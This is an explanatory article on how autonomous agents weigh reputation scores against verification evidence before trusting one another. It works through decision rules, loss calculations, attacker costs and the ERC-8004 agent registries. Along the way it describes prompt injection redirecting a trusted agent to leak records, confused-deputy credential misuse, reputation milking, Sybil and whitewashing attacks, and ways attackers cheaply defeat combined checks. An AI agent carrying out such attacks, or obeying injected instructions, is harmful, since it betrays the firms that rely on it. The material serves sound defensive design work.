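# Combining reputation and verification when autonomous agents decide whom to trust

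## Reputation, verification and three ways to combine them

An autonomous agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation without asking for approval at each step. Most new ones run on a large language model. Agents also deal with each other, and before one hires another, pays it or gives it data, it has to decide whether to trust the other agent.

Suppose a purchasing agent for a small import firm needs a customs file translated. An agent it has never dealt with offers to do the job and asks for payment in advance and read access to the firm's shipping records. This second agent's rating in a public directory is close to the maximum, and its offer carries a valid digital signature.

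The purchasing agent is the relying agent, the agent or service that must decide whether to allow another's action. Its value at risk is what it stands to lose if it decides wrongly, which here is the advance and any harm that follows if the shipping records leak. The rating is a reputation score, a number the directory computes from reports or records of an agent's past conduct. The signature is one form of verification evidence, which is anything about an agent or its action that the relying agent can check instead of taking on trust, such as certificates, proofs and audit results. Both signals look good here, but neither shows that the stranger will translate the file correctly and keep the records private, and the two could as easily have disagreed. The relying agent therefore needs to know what each signal is worth and needs a rule for combining them.

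### What a rating is evidence of

A rating records what other parties reported about an agent's earlier jobs. Hazard and Singh, in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Reputation is a community's general belief about an agent, trustworthiness is how good the agent objectively is, and trust is one party's own assessment of the agent. An agent's reputation can therefore differ from its trustworthiness.

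*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that the delegator sets for each task. This distinction is closer to the purchasing agent's problem. A translator with a good public history may still fall short of the threshold for confidential records. According to the framework, an agent can also easily inflate its history by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. For example, a translator could earn the same rating as the stranger's from hundreds of good reports on restaurant menus.

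In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare the trust assumptions behind recent agent protocols. They write that past conduct predicts future conduct only if participants report honestly, identities last long enough for a history to matter, and agents care about future business. An agent that plans to leave the market doesn't care about future business, so it can behave well on small jobs and then cheat on a large one, a tactic Hu and Rong call reputation milking.

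Reputation is a weaker guide when agents run on language models. Hidden instructions in a document can redirect a model that reads it (prompt injection), so an agent with an honest record may turn harmful in the middle of a job. Its operator may also replace the underlying model overnight, and the agent's rating will not change until somebody complains. Hu and Rong therefore propose putting an agent on probation after every major update.

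### What a check can prove

The valid signature on the offer shows that the holder of a certain key sent it and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the action is safe. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) sorts evidence by the claim it can support. Identity evidence, which is all the stranger has supplied, supports a claim about who or what an agent is. Delegation evidence supports a claim that somebody passed authority to the agent, for instance that a translation company lets it take orders. Authorization evidence supports a claim that an agent making a specific request, such as to read certain records now, satisfies the policy that applies. Execution evidence concerns what the agent then did, and audit evidence lets somebody trace it afterwards.

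Identity and delegation, they argue, may be necessary for authorization, but neither is sufficient for it. They propose a formal relation to fill the gap. A request in their model names the agent, the action, the resource, the context, the version of the policy, a one-time number and a time. The agent produces a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that. The proof is valid only if four conditions hold together:

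agent matches ∧ request matches ∧ context matches ∧ policy satisfied

Each condition prevents a particular misuse. If the proof did not have to match the agent, a second agent could reuse it. If it did not have to match the request, a proof made for one file could be used to open another. A proof that was not tied to its context would still pass after circumstances had changed, and one that did not include the policy would not show whether the request was permitted. The gateway that receives the proof also rejects it if the one-time number has already been used or the proof has expired.

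Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge several open problems. The agent generates the proof before it acts, so the proof doesn't force it to execute the request it described. Circumstances may also change between the check and the act, and if the policy is badly written, a valid proof can certify a wrong decision. Tying the proof to the act requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as an attestation, which is a checkable statement of what software, model or configuration an agent is running. Their prototype shows that part of the scheme works as software, binding the agent and its plan but not the context or execution. Their security arguments are still sketches rather than full proofs.

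An agent with genuine credentials can also be compromised. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the old problem of the confused deputy, in this case an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials. The agent can then leak records even though it passes every identity check.

Checking the finished work is a separate task, and the framework lists four methods for it. The client can inspect the result directly, for example by running tests on delivered code. It can hire a trusted auditor. It can demand a cryptographic proof that a given program ran correctly on a given input. Or it can ask several agents to judge the work and reward those who side with the majority. If nobody at the import firm can read the language of a translation, the firm is mostly limited to an auditor or a panel of agents, because a proof of correct execution would not show that the translation is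 good.

All of this comes too late for the decision about the advance. But under the framework, the client then issues a signed receipt for the completed task, which enters the translator's public record. A reputation can therefore consist of verification evidence about earlier jobs, so the two signals overlap.

### Why one signal cannot stand in for the other

Game theory distinguishes two problems for an agent that relies on another. In a signalling problem, agents hold private information about what they are, so the relying agent may pick a bad one (adverse selection). In a sanctioning problem, the other agent chooses how to behave after the deal and needs a reason to behave well (moral hazard). Hazard and Singh link signalling to an agent's capabilities, or what it can do, which can be estimated statistically from its past. They link sanctioning to its preferences, or what it will do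 when it has the choice, which the prospect of penalties can influence. In their terms, reputation concerns an agent's past behaviour and trust concerns its future behaviour.

Most dealings mix signalling and sanctioning. The paper measures the mixture by comparing how much money depends on whom an agent deals with and how much depends on what the parties then do. In its example, a buyer chooses between two sellers who both claim to have refurbished a laptop. Averaged over the three parties, the choice of partner makes a difference of $133 and the choice of behaviour $167. Signalling therefore accounts for about 44 per cent of what is at stake and sanctioning for about 56 per cent. The paper gives the sanctioning share as 0.66, which does not follow from its own figures.

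Hazard and Singh do not discuss signatures or attestations, but their distinction between signalling and sanctioning helps to show what each contributes. A rating serves mainly the signalling problem, because it helps to tell a good translator from a bad one. It also serves as a sanction, since a translator loses future work after a bad report. Identity evidence ties the record, and any later penalty, to one key; without it, neither would attach to anyone in particular. It does not measure skill or, by itself, deter anyone. An attestation helps to establish whether the software now making the offer is the software that earned the rating, which cannot be determined from the record.

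### Six sources of trust

A relying agent can base its trust on more than ratings and checks. Hu and Rong find six sources of trust in the protocols they compare.

| Source | What the relying agent goes by | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | A careless or captured issuer; slow revocation |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
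| Proof | Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, attestations from secure hardware | Cost; covers only what one can specify in advance |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent forfeits for misconduct | Somebody must detect the misconduct; an attacker may accept the loss |
| Reputation | Ratings and history | Fake raters, collusion, slow reaction, no record for newcomers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Escapes from the sandbox; a less useful agent |

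Brief and proof are both verification evidence, but a claim counts as such only once somebody checks it. The relying agent learns little about the stranger from stake or constraint. Stake reduces the value at risk by putting up money against a loss, and constraint does so by capping the damage.

They argue that no single source is enough, and that layering sources helps because one can supply what another lacks. Collateral deters only if there are objective grounds for taking it away, which proofs and audits provide. A good reputation gives an agent one more thing to lose. Constraints reduce the number of things that need proving. Proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", so an agent can prove that it faithfully carried out a harmful policy.

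They turn this into four tiers. For reading public data, claims and credentials are enough, and reputation may influence how traffic is routed but must not be used to deny access. Small, reversible payments require signed intents, small refundable bonds and, before caps are lifted, a minimal reputation. Actions with material consequences require an attestation, a proof or the agreement of several validators for each transaction. Reputation may help rank the candidates here, but it never replaces the proof. Safety-critical work requires all of these safeguards and human oversight. The stranger's offer spans two tiers, because a small advance might be recoverable but a leaked record is not.

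The case is plausible, though it rests on a comparison of designs and not on data about how often layered systems fail. It also goes further than current practice. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, has one registry for feedback and another for independent validation of work. *AgentValve* (Xiong et al., 2026) reports that the ERC-8004 contracts have been live since January 2026. A relying agent that looks up both entries still has to decide how to use them.

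### The three rules

The names of the rules come from research on how people screen job applicants, loans and products. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, studied shoppers who first screen out some alternatives and then choose among the rest. The rules apply to agents with little change. Let r be the reputation score and v the result of verification, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a and b be their respective pass marks, w the weight on reputation, 1 − w the weight on verification, and T the total the weighted rule requires.

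- The conjunctive rule allows the action if every required signal passes its own test: r ≥ a and v ≥ b.
- The weighted rule adds the signals and allows the action if the total is high enough: w·r + (1 − w)·v ≥ T.
- The disjunctive rule allows the action if any one signal passes: r ≥ a or v ≥ b.

Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, define a family of rules in which an alternative must meet at least t of m criteria. The rule is conjunctive when t = m, disjunctive when t = 1, and in between otherwise. Someone left with too few candidates under a strict rule can lower t and require, say, two criteria out of three. They also show that if every signal is a plain pass or fail, an equally weighted sum with the threshold at t gives the same decisions. A system that computes a weighted score may therefore still be applying a conjunction.

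The same thing happens in the commoner case where the rating has degrees and the check does not. A signature is valid (v = 1) or it isn't (v = 0). A failed check leaves the stranger with at most w, and a passed one gives it 1 − w before anyone looks at the rating. Everything then depends on where T lies:

| Threshold | What the weighted rule amounts to |
|---|---|
| T above both weights | Conjunctive: the check must pass and the rating must be high enough |
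| T above neither weight | Disjunctive: the check alone is enough, and so is a rating of at least T/w |
| T above w only | The check decides and the rating is irrelevant |
| T above 1 − w only | A real trade-off: a failed check raises the rating that the agent needs |

Only the rule in the last row weighs two signals in the sense people usually mean, where a high value on one signal makes up for a low or missing value on another. This is called compensation. Its opposite is a gate, a mandatory check that blocks the action if it fails, regardless of the other signals. A conjunctive rule makes every signal a gate, while a disjunctive rule has no gates. A weighted rule isn't designed to have gates, but a signal becomes one if the other signals can't add up to the threshold without it. Designers can also put a gate before a weighted sum, so that the sum only ranks agents that have passed the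 check.

It can be hard to tell from past decisions whether a rule lets strength on one measure compensate for weakness on another. Kohli and Jedidi fitted a weighted model and a count rule to records of 569 patients with breast tumours, and both fitted about equally well. For a hypothetical tumour with low values on two characteristics and high values on the others, the weighted model gave a 0.16 per cent probability of malignancy, while the count rule gave a probability above 50 per cent. The sample contained no such tumour, so they could not tell from the data which prediction was right. An agent with an excellent record and a failed check is a similar mixed case, and a reviewer who sees only ordinary requests in a log cannot tell how a rule would treat it.

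When both signals have degrees, the conjunctive rule takes their minimum and the disjunctive rule takes their maximum. KeyNote, a language for access credentials, uses the minimum and maximum this way, and *QuanTM* (West, Aviv and colleagues, 2009) built on KeyNote in a design that set out to combine such credentials with reputation scores. A weighted average always lies between the minimum and the maximum. So if r and v share one scale and all three rules share one threshold, the weighted rule allows everything the conjunctive rule allows, and the disjunctive rule allows everything the weighted rule allows and possibly more.

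### Errors, fake identities and missing signals

A false admission occurs when the relying agent allows an action it should have refused, and a false refusal occurs when it refuses an action it should have allowed. Because the rules nest in this way, the conjunctive rule never makes more false admissions than the others at a common threshold, and it never makes fewer false refusals. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Kohli and Jedidi make this point about the cutoff for a cancer diagnosis, where missing a tumour is the worse mistake. For an agent, that harm depends on the value at risk, which a reputation score does not include. Xiong and colleagues observe that a buyer that turns a global score directly into a payment decision may expose an arbitrarily large sum, because nothing in the score limits the loss.

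Adversaries cause some errors. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence, for example by rating itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of ERC-8004, reports Sybil-style manipulation on all three blockchains it examined. In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Hazard and Singh describe both tactics in terms of what it takes to acquire an identity and to discard one. This may be only the time needed to type a screen name, or it may include background checks and a substantial fee.

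A bare signature check does not stop such attacks, because anyone can generate a thousand keys that all sign correctly. The check helps when the identity behind the key was hard to get, or when the check verifies something other than identity. Under a disjunctive rule, the attacker doesn't have to pass the check, because an inflated rating is enough. A conjunctive rule makes the attacker beat both signals, but it also rejects honest agents that can show only one.

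The honest agent most likely to be in that position is the newcomer with no record yet, a difficulty known as the cold start problem. If reputation is a gate, the newcomer cannot work and so never acquires a reputation. Hu and Rong recommend third-party credentials and small bonds for low-impact tasks as ways in. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for agents in software engineering, still lists mechanisms for cold start among its open challenges.

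Cold start is one case of a missing signal, which the formulas above don't cover because r or v has no value. The relying agent can refuse, count the missing signal as zero, or leave it out and decide on what remains. Under a conjunctive rule, refusal is the natural reading. In the KeyNote example in West and colleagues, an online shop that asks to query a database without the required approval from a trusted seller gets the answer False by default. Leaving the missing signal out would let an agent pass on the other one alone, so an agent with a bad record would do best to arrive under a new name. Under a disjunctive rule, a missing signal does no harm as long as the other one passes.

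How a missing rating is treated matters most under the weighted rule. Counting it as zero punishes honest newcomers, because they get the same total as an equally verified agent that everyone has complained about, and they can score at most 1 − w. If the rule instead leaves the rating out and gives verification the full weight, it rewards whitewashing, because a newcomer with a flawless check scores 1, more than an established agent with the same check and a few bad reviews.

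Some designs distinguish missing evidence from a failed check. In the database example, West and colleagues use a third value, Maybe, for requests where permission is unclear, and a separate decision step then considers reputation, context and cost. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes replaying an agent's recorded work to check whether it ran the model it declared. The scheme lowers an agent by one trust tier if it has not committed to reproducible output. A replay check on such an agent returns "inconclusive", and the scheme reserves "violation" for an output that fails to match.

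## One payment decided under each rule

Suppose many agents like the translator ask the import firm for an advance, and the purchasing agent runs two pass/fail tests on each. The example and its figures are invented.

The reputation test requires a rating above a pass mark. The verification test requires an attestation that the agent is running software an auditor has approved. Honest agents pass the reputation test with probability 0.80 and the verification test with probability 0.90. They sometimes fail because they are new or because an attestation has expired. Malicious agents, which take the advance and deliver nothing, pass the reputation test with probability 0.20 and the verification test with probability 0.05. Verification is therefore better both at accepting honest agents and at rejecting malicious ones.

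We assume for now that the two results are independent within each group, so among honest agents, and likewise among malicious ones, an agent's rating doesn't help predict whether it will pass verification. A rule that requires passing both tests then admits 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 per cent of honest agents and 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 per cent of malicious ones. A rule that accepts passing either test refuses only agents that fail both, so it admits 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 98 per cent of honest agents and 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24 per cent of malicious ones.

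### The loss that decides between them

Let 5 per cent of the agents be malicious. An honest admission is worth 1 to the firm, a malicious one costs L, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the firm gains $50 from a properly translated file, an L of 8 stands for a loss of $400. Out of 10,000 requests, the two tests produce four groups:

| Test results | Honest agents | Malicious agents | Honest agents per malicious one |
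|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 6,840 | 5 | 1,368 |
| Passes verification only | 1,710 | 20 | 85.5 |
| Passes reputation only | 760 | 95 | 8 |
| Fails both | 190 | 380 | 0.5 |

The firm gains 1 for each honest agent it admits and loses L for each malicious one, so it should admit a group as long as L is smaller than that group's number in the last column. When L is below 8, the firm should admit everyone who passes at least one test, which is the "either" rule. Between 8 and 85.5, it should rely on verification alone and reject agents that have only a good rating. Above 85.5, it should require both verification and a good rating.

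Regardless of test results, the firm does best to admit every agent if L is below 0.5 and to refuse every agent if L is above 1,368. Reputation alone is never the best rule, because it admits a group with 8 honest agents per malicious one and refuses a group with 85.5.

The net value of each rule per 10,000 requests shows how much a wrong choice costs:

| Rule | Honest admitted | Malicious admitted | Value at L = 5 | Value at L = 40 | Value at L = 200 |
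|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 98% | 24% | 8,710 | 4,510 | −14,690 |
| Reputation alone | 80% | 20% | 7,100 | 3,600 | −12,400 |
| Verification alone | 90% | 5% | 8,425 | 7,550 | 3,550 |
| Both | 72% | 1% | 6,815 | 6,640 | 5,840 |

These losses amount to $250, $2,000 and $10,000. They could result from a small advance, a large advance and a leak of the shipping records. The purchasing agent has reason to use a different rule for each, even when the same translator makes all three requests. Delegators in *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly set a threshold for each task.

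Both boundaries also scale with the ratio of honest to malicious agents, which is 19 to 1 here. If only 1 per cent of agents were malicious, "either" would be best up to a loss of about 42, and verification alone from there up to about 446. If 20 per cent were malicious, the boundaries would fall to about 1.7 and 18. A purchasing agent with only a rough estimate of this share may therefore choose the wrong rule.

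### Why a second test can make a decision worse

At L = 40, verification alone is worth 7,550. Requiring a good rating as well stops 20 more malicious agents, which saves 800, but it also turns away 1,710 honest ones, so the value falls to 6,640. Accepting a good rating in place of the check lowers the value further, because it admits 760 more honest agents but also 95 more malicious ones, who cost 3,800. The rating does carry information about honesty, but at this loss the firm does better with verification alone than with either rule that adds the rating.

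Daugman (2000), in *Biometric Decision Landscapes*, made the same point about biometric tests of identity, such as voice and fingerprint recognition. Combining two independent tests makes one of the two error rates lower than the strong test's and the other higher than the weak test's. Daugman finds some truth in two common intuitions, that more information must improve a decision and that a strong test and a weak one will average out.

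In his example, the weak test admits 1 in 100 impostors and refuses 1 in 100 genuine users, while the strong test makes each error 1 time in 1,000. Over 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the weak test alone makes 2,000 errors and the strong test alone makes 200. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,099 false admissions and 1 false refusal, and requiring both reverses those numbers. Either way the total is 1,100 errors, halfway between the two tests' totals and 5.5 times as many as the strong test makes alone.

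Daugman's total counts both kinds of error equally, although he notes that their consequences vary by application. A false refusal may be worse with a customer, and a false admission may be worse in a military setting. In the constructed example, a combination is justified when L is above 85.5, because the extra false refusals are then worth accepting.

Both calculations hold the pass marks fixed. Daugman writes that a weak test can help if its pass mark moves. Under the conjunctive rule, its false refusal rate must fall below twice the strong test's error rate, and under the disjunctive rule the same limit applies to its false admission rate. If the aim is fewer errors in total, his formulas imply a stricter limit of roughly the strong test's own error rate, which is 0.1 per cent in his example. If the weak test falsely refuses 0.15 per cent of genuine users, it is within Daugman's limit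 of 0.2 per cent, but under the conjunctive rule the two tests together falsely refuse about 250 of the 100,000 genuine users. The strong test alone makes only 200 errors of both kinds combined.

Two tests of equal power are an easier case. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman gives the example of requiring a match on both eyes. His iris-recognition algorithms can then tolerate disagreement on up to 38 per cent of the bits compared, which greatly reduces false refusals while false admissions remain extremely unlikely.

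*Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* (Tao and Veldhuis, 2008) describes a method that tunes all the pass marks together. It fixes the false admission rate the system may have, then searches for the combination of pass marks that refuses the fewest genuine users. If the tests are independent, the combined rule is never worse than any single test. Under the conjunctive rule, if a test would only do harm, the search sets its pass mark so low that everybody passes and the test has no effect.

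The purchasing agent could do something similar by lowering the pass mark for ratings. Suppose 97 per cent of honest agents and 60 per cent of malicious ones clear the lower mark. Requiring both tests then admits 87.3 per cent of honest agents and 3 per cent of malicious ones. This lenient gate beats verification alone once L exceeds about 26, and the original strict gate beats the lenient one only once L exceeds about 145. A weak signal can therefore be a useful gate at much smaller losses if it screens out only the worst cases.

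However, tuning requires data on how honest and malicious agents score, and a relying agent often has little data on malicious ones. Tuning also can't recover information that a pass/fail result has discarded. Combining the underlying scores can do much better than Daugman's example suggests. *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that combining one fingerprint with a face cut false refusals by 64 to 85 per cent at a constant false admission rate of 1 in 10,000.

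### What weights add

Suppose the purchasing agent gives reputation a weight of 0.6 and verification a weight of 0.4, but still records each as 0 or 1. An agent's total can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, so moving the threshold produces just three rules that use the signals:

- With a threshold above 0 and up to 0.4, either signal is enough.
- With a threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6, reputation alone decides.
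- With a threshold above 0.6 and up to 1, an agent needs both.

None of these rules uses verification alone, which is the best rule for every loss between 8 and 85.5. To get that rule, the designer would have to give verification the larger weight. A threshold of 0.5 produces the one rule that is never best in the example, though it may look like a compromise between the two signals. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes the same overlap between weights and gates, and proves when a weighted sum of pass/fail signals makes the same decisions as a rule that requires every signal to pass.

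A high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other only if the signals have degrees. Suppose the rating and the verification result both range from 0 to 1, where the verification result could be, for example, the share of an auditor's checks that the agent's software passes. With the same weights and a threshold of 0.6, an agent with a perfect rating of 1.0 and a verification result of 0 scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the firm pays it.

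Two other formulas score this agent differently. The minimum takes the lower of the two values and is the conjunctive rule for signals with degrees. The weighted geometric mean raises each signal to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which here gives r^0.6 × v^0.4. A high signal can partly offset a low one, but the result is zero whenever either signal is zero.

| Reputation | Verification | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean | Minimum |
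|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum admits all four agents, the geometric mean admits the last two, and the minimum admits only the last. An agent with a perfect rating needs no verification under the weighted sum, a verification result of about 0.28 under the geometric mean, and 0.6 under the minimum. Under the geometric mean, the weaker one signal gets, the more the other must rise to offset each further drop. But if the firm records a missing rating as zero, a newcomer's geometric mean is zero whatever its verification result.

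The advantage of plain addition is that everybody can follow it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a score for the tools that agents use, starting at 100 and falling as weighted penalties accumulate. It uses a linear formula because vendors have to agree on how they derive the scores, and because multiplied penalties could let one misconfiguration drive a score to zero. The drawback is that good results on other measures can compensate for a very bad one. On a measure with weight 0.3, the worst possible penalty removes only 30 points, so a tool with no other penalties keeps 70. That may be acceptable for a configuration error, but it would be hard to defend if the tool had failed a check that it is what its vendor says it is.

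A weighted sum can include a cap that limits how far a high score compensates for a low one. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, adds ten weighted scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, the framework caps the total at 30, whatever the other scores are. With a similar cap for low verification results, the agent with a perfect rating and no verification would score 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the purchasing agent would refuse it. An agent with a perfect rating and a verification result of 0.31 would still score about 0.72, because the cap applies only to very low results and a high rating can still compensate for moderately weak ones.

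*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) rejects averaging altogether. It counts an agent's result on a benchmark task as trustworthy only if four conditions hold: regrading confirms the pass, the answer rests on evidence, nobody has confirmed a serious false claim in the run, and repeated runs agree. It argues that each failure calls for a different response, and an average hides which one occurred. The purchasing agent has the same reason to keep its signals separate. It can ask an agent with an expired attestation for a new one, but it might offer an agent with a mediocre rating a smaller advance.

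### When the same agents pass both tests

The 1 per cent figure for "both" holds only if malicious agents' results on the two tests are independent. If every malicious agent that passes verification also passes the reputation test, requiring both admits 5 per cent of malicious agents, the same as verification alone, even though the separate pass rates are still 5 and 20 per cent. If nothing changes for honest agents, requiring both still turns away 18 per cent of them that verification alone would have admitted, so it is worse than verification alone at every value of L.

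A single attack can easily defeat both a rating and an attestation. A prompt injection that redirects an established translation agent changes neither its software nor its rating, so the agent passes both tests and still leaks the records.

Partial overlap matters too. Let c be the share of malicious agents passing verification that also pass the reputation test. Verification alone admits 25 malicious agents per 10,000 requests. Adding the reputation test stops 25 × (1 − c) of them and costs the firm 1,710 honest ones, so it is worthwhile only if

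L > 68.4 / (1 − c).

With independent signals, c is 0.20 and the boundary is 85.5, as before. The boundary rises to about 137 at c = 0.5 and 684 at c = 0.9. At c = 1, no loss is large enough. The disjunctive rule does slightly better when the signals overlap, because more of the malicious agents that pass one check also pass the other, so fewer get in overall. With complete overlap, it admits 20 per cent of malicious agents instead of 24, and it remains better than verification alone until L reaches about 10.

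Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured a similar effect in checks on agents' actions. They generated 2,880 scenarios in which an agent proposes to change a computer system, for example by altering the structure of a database. Two verification calls to small language models must both accept the proposal. In some scenarios, the approval for the change is no longer valid, but the models read an outdated copy of the data that still shows it.

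When two different models read data from the same source, they jointly approved 62.9 per cent of the unsafe proposals. Alone, one approved 75.0 per cent and the other 63.6 per cent, so requiring both to approve was barely safer than relying on the better model. If their errors had been independent, they would have jointly approved about 48 per cent. When one of the models read an independent source instead, joint approvals fell to 22.9 per cent. Across the experiment, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

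Neither check in that experiment is a reputation, and Zheng and colleagues built shared faults into many of the scenarios, so the size of the effect does not carry over to other settings. A further test on questions about financial documents did not reproduce the effect. Independent evidence also had a drawback, since the second model rejected 62.8 per cent of safe proposals when it read only the independent source. Still, the experiment supports asking where each signal's evidence comes from before counting that signal as a separate vote.

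Other fields have had this problem too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. It also discusses N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Researchers concluded from an experiment that the teams' mistakes were not independent. Reliability engineers account for shared failures with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

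How much this changes a design depends on the setting. Tao and Veldhuis found that when biometric scores were dependent, pass marks chosen as if they were independent were often close to the best ones, even though the error estimates could be wrong. Their experiments did not test deliberate forgery. An adversary looks for the cases in which both tests fail, and a purchasing agent would need a long log to notice them, because malicious agents pass verification in only 25 of 10,000 requests.

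### What an attacker has to pay

So far the pass rates have been fixed, but an attacker can spend money to change its own. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to calculate what an attack costs. An analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways to reach it, or the steps it requires, underneath. The goal costs as much as the cheapest of these if any one is enough, or their sum if the attacker needs them all.

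Suppose faking a passing rating costs $200 and getting past verification costs $1,500. These prices are also made up, although measured prices exist for false reputation on ERC-8004. An attacker pays $1,500 under verification alone, up to $1,700 under the conjunctive rule, and $200 under the disjunctive rule. Compared with verification alone, requiring reputation as well raises the attacker's cost by at most $200, while accepting reputation instead lowers it by $1,300.

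The conjunctive rule costs the attacker less than the sum of defeating each test separately if one purchase defeats both. If the attacker can take over an established agent for $900, it gets a good rating and a valid attestation together. Because of this overlap, the attack costs $900 whether the firm requires both tests or verification alone, and the reputation gate adds nothing to the attacker's cost.

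Schneier points out that a defender can ignore attacks that cost more than the attacker stands to gain, but an attack on the small advance can be profitable. At L = 6, a loss of $300, the earlier calculation favours "either". An attacker who spends $200 on a false rating and keeps a $300 advance makes $100. The same rating may also work on ten firms before complaints bring it down, which reduces its cost to $20 per fraud. More attackers will then arrive, and the malicious share won't stay at 5 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, the boundary for "either" drops to about 1.7, so "either" is no longer the best rule at L = 6. The break-even losses therefore hold only while attacks are unprofitable at current prices.

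Under a weighted rule, the attacker buys the cheapest mix of signals that reaches the threshold. Suppose again that the signals have degrees, with weights of 0.6 for the rating and 0.4 for verification and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose also that the price of each signal rises in proportion to its score, up to $200 for a perfect rating and $1,500 for perfect verification. Under the weighted sum, the attacker needs only a perfect rating, which costs $200. Under the weighted geometric mean, it also needs a verification score of 0.28, which brings the total to about $618. The minimum rule requires 0.6 on both signals, which costs $1,020. Raising the weighted sum's threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would force the attacker to buy $375 of verification as well, because the rating can't go above 1.

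Evidence from biometrics shows that attackers can exploit such mixes. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* found that false admissions to a system that combines several traits rose dramatically when an attacker faked only the face or only the fingerprint. Designers had long assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait.

In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) compared several formulas on a system of this kind. They set every threshold so that the system refused 2 per cent of genuine users, then tested it with real attacks that used fake fingerprints or fake faces, one trait at a time.

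| Rule | False admissions with no faking | With a fake fingerprint | With a fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |

The product of two scores ranks cases in the same order as an equally weighted geometric mean. It did about as well as the sum against fake fingerprints and better against fake faces. The minimum did worst against fake fingerprints, although it is the strictest formula at a common threshold. It rejects a genuine user who has one poor reading, so the threshold must be low to keep such refusals to 2 per cent. An impostor then needs only a modest score on the trait they have not faked. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 26 percentage points in the fingerprint column, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A purchasing agent that lowers its pass marks until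 it rarely rejects honest translators may get less protection from requiring both signals than the attacker's $1,700 cost suggests.

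## ERC-8004: a public registry that leaves the rule to its readers

The example assumed that a fake rating costs $200. Researchers have measured the real cost in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, and it is typically less than six cents.

### What the three registries hold

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum is a blockchain that can also run programs, called smart contracts. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three smart contracts to help agents from different organisations find each other and decide whom to trust.

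The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and, in the version now running, a token that points to a registration file stored elsewhere. The owner uses that file to describe the agent, list the addresses of its services and name the kinds of trust evidence it supports. The owner can transfer the token. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so a new owner also gets the agent's record.

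The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. Each record has a number and up to two tags, which are short labels for what the number measures. A record can also link to a file with further details, such as a proof of payment.

The Validation Registry records checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and submits a fingerprint of the data needed for the check, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. A validator could rerun the job with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly, or examine an attestation from secure hardware. Because the owner chooses the validator, a score of 100 means little to another agent that doesn't know who gave it.

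De Rossi and colleagues want security to be "proportional to value at risk", and their examples range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Developers choose which kind of evidence to use. The standard sets no loss threshold for moving a task from client feedback to validation, and no rule for when the two conflict. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a later draft, adds that the registry can prove which file belongs to which agent, but not that the agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

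### Four conditions for a usable score

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and five colleagues collected every identity and feedback record from the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. The records run from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
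| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

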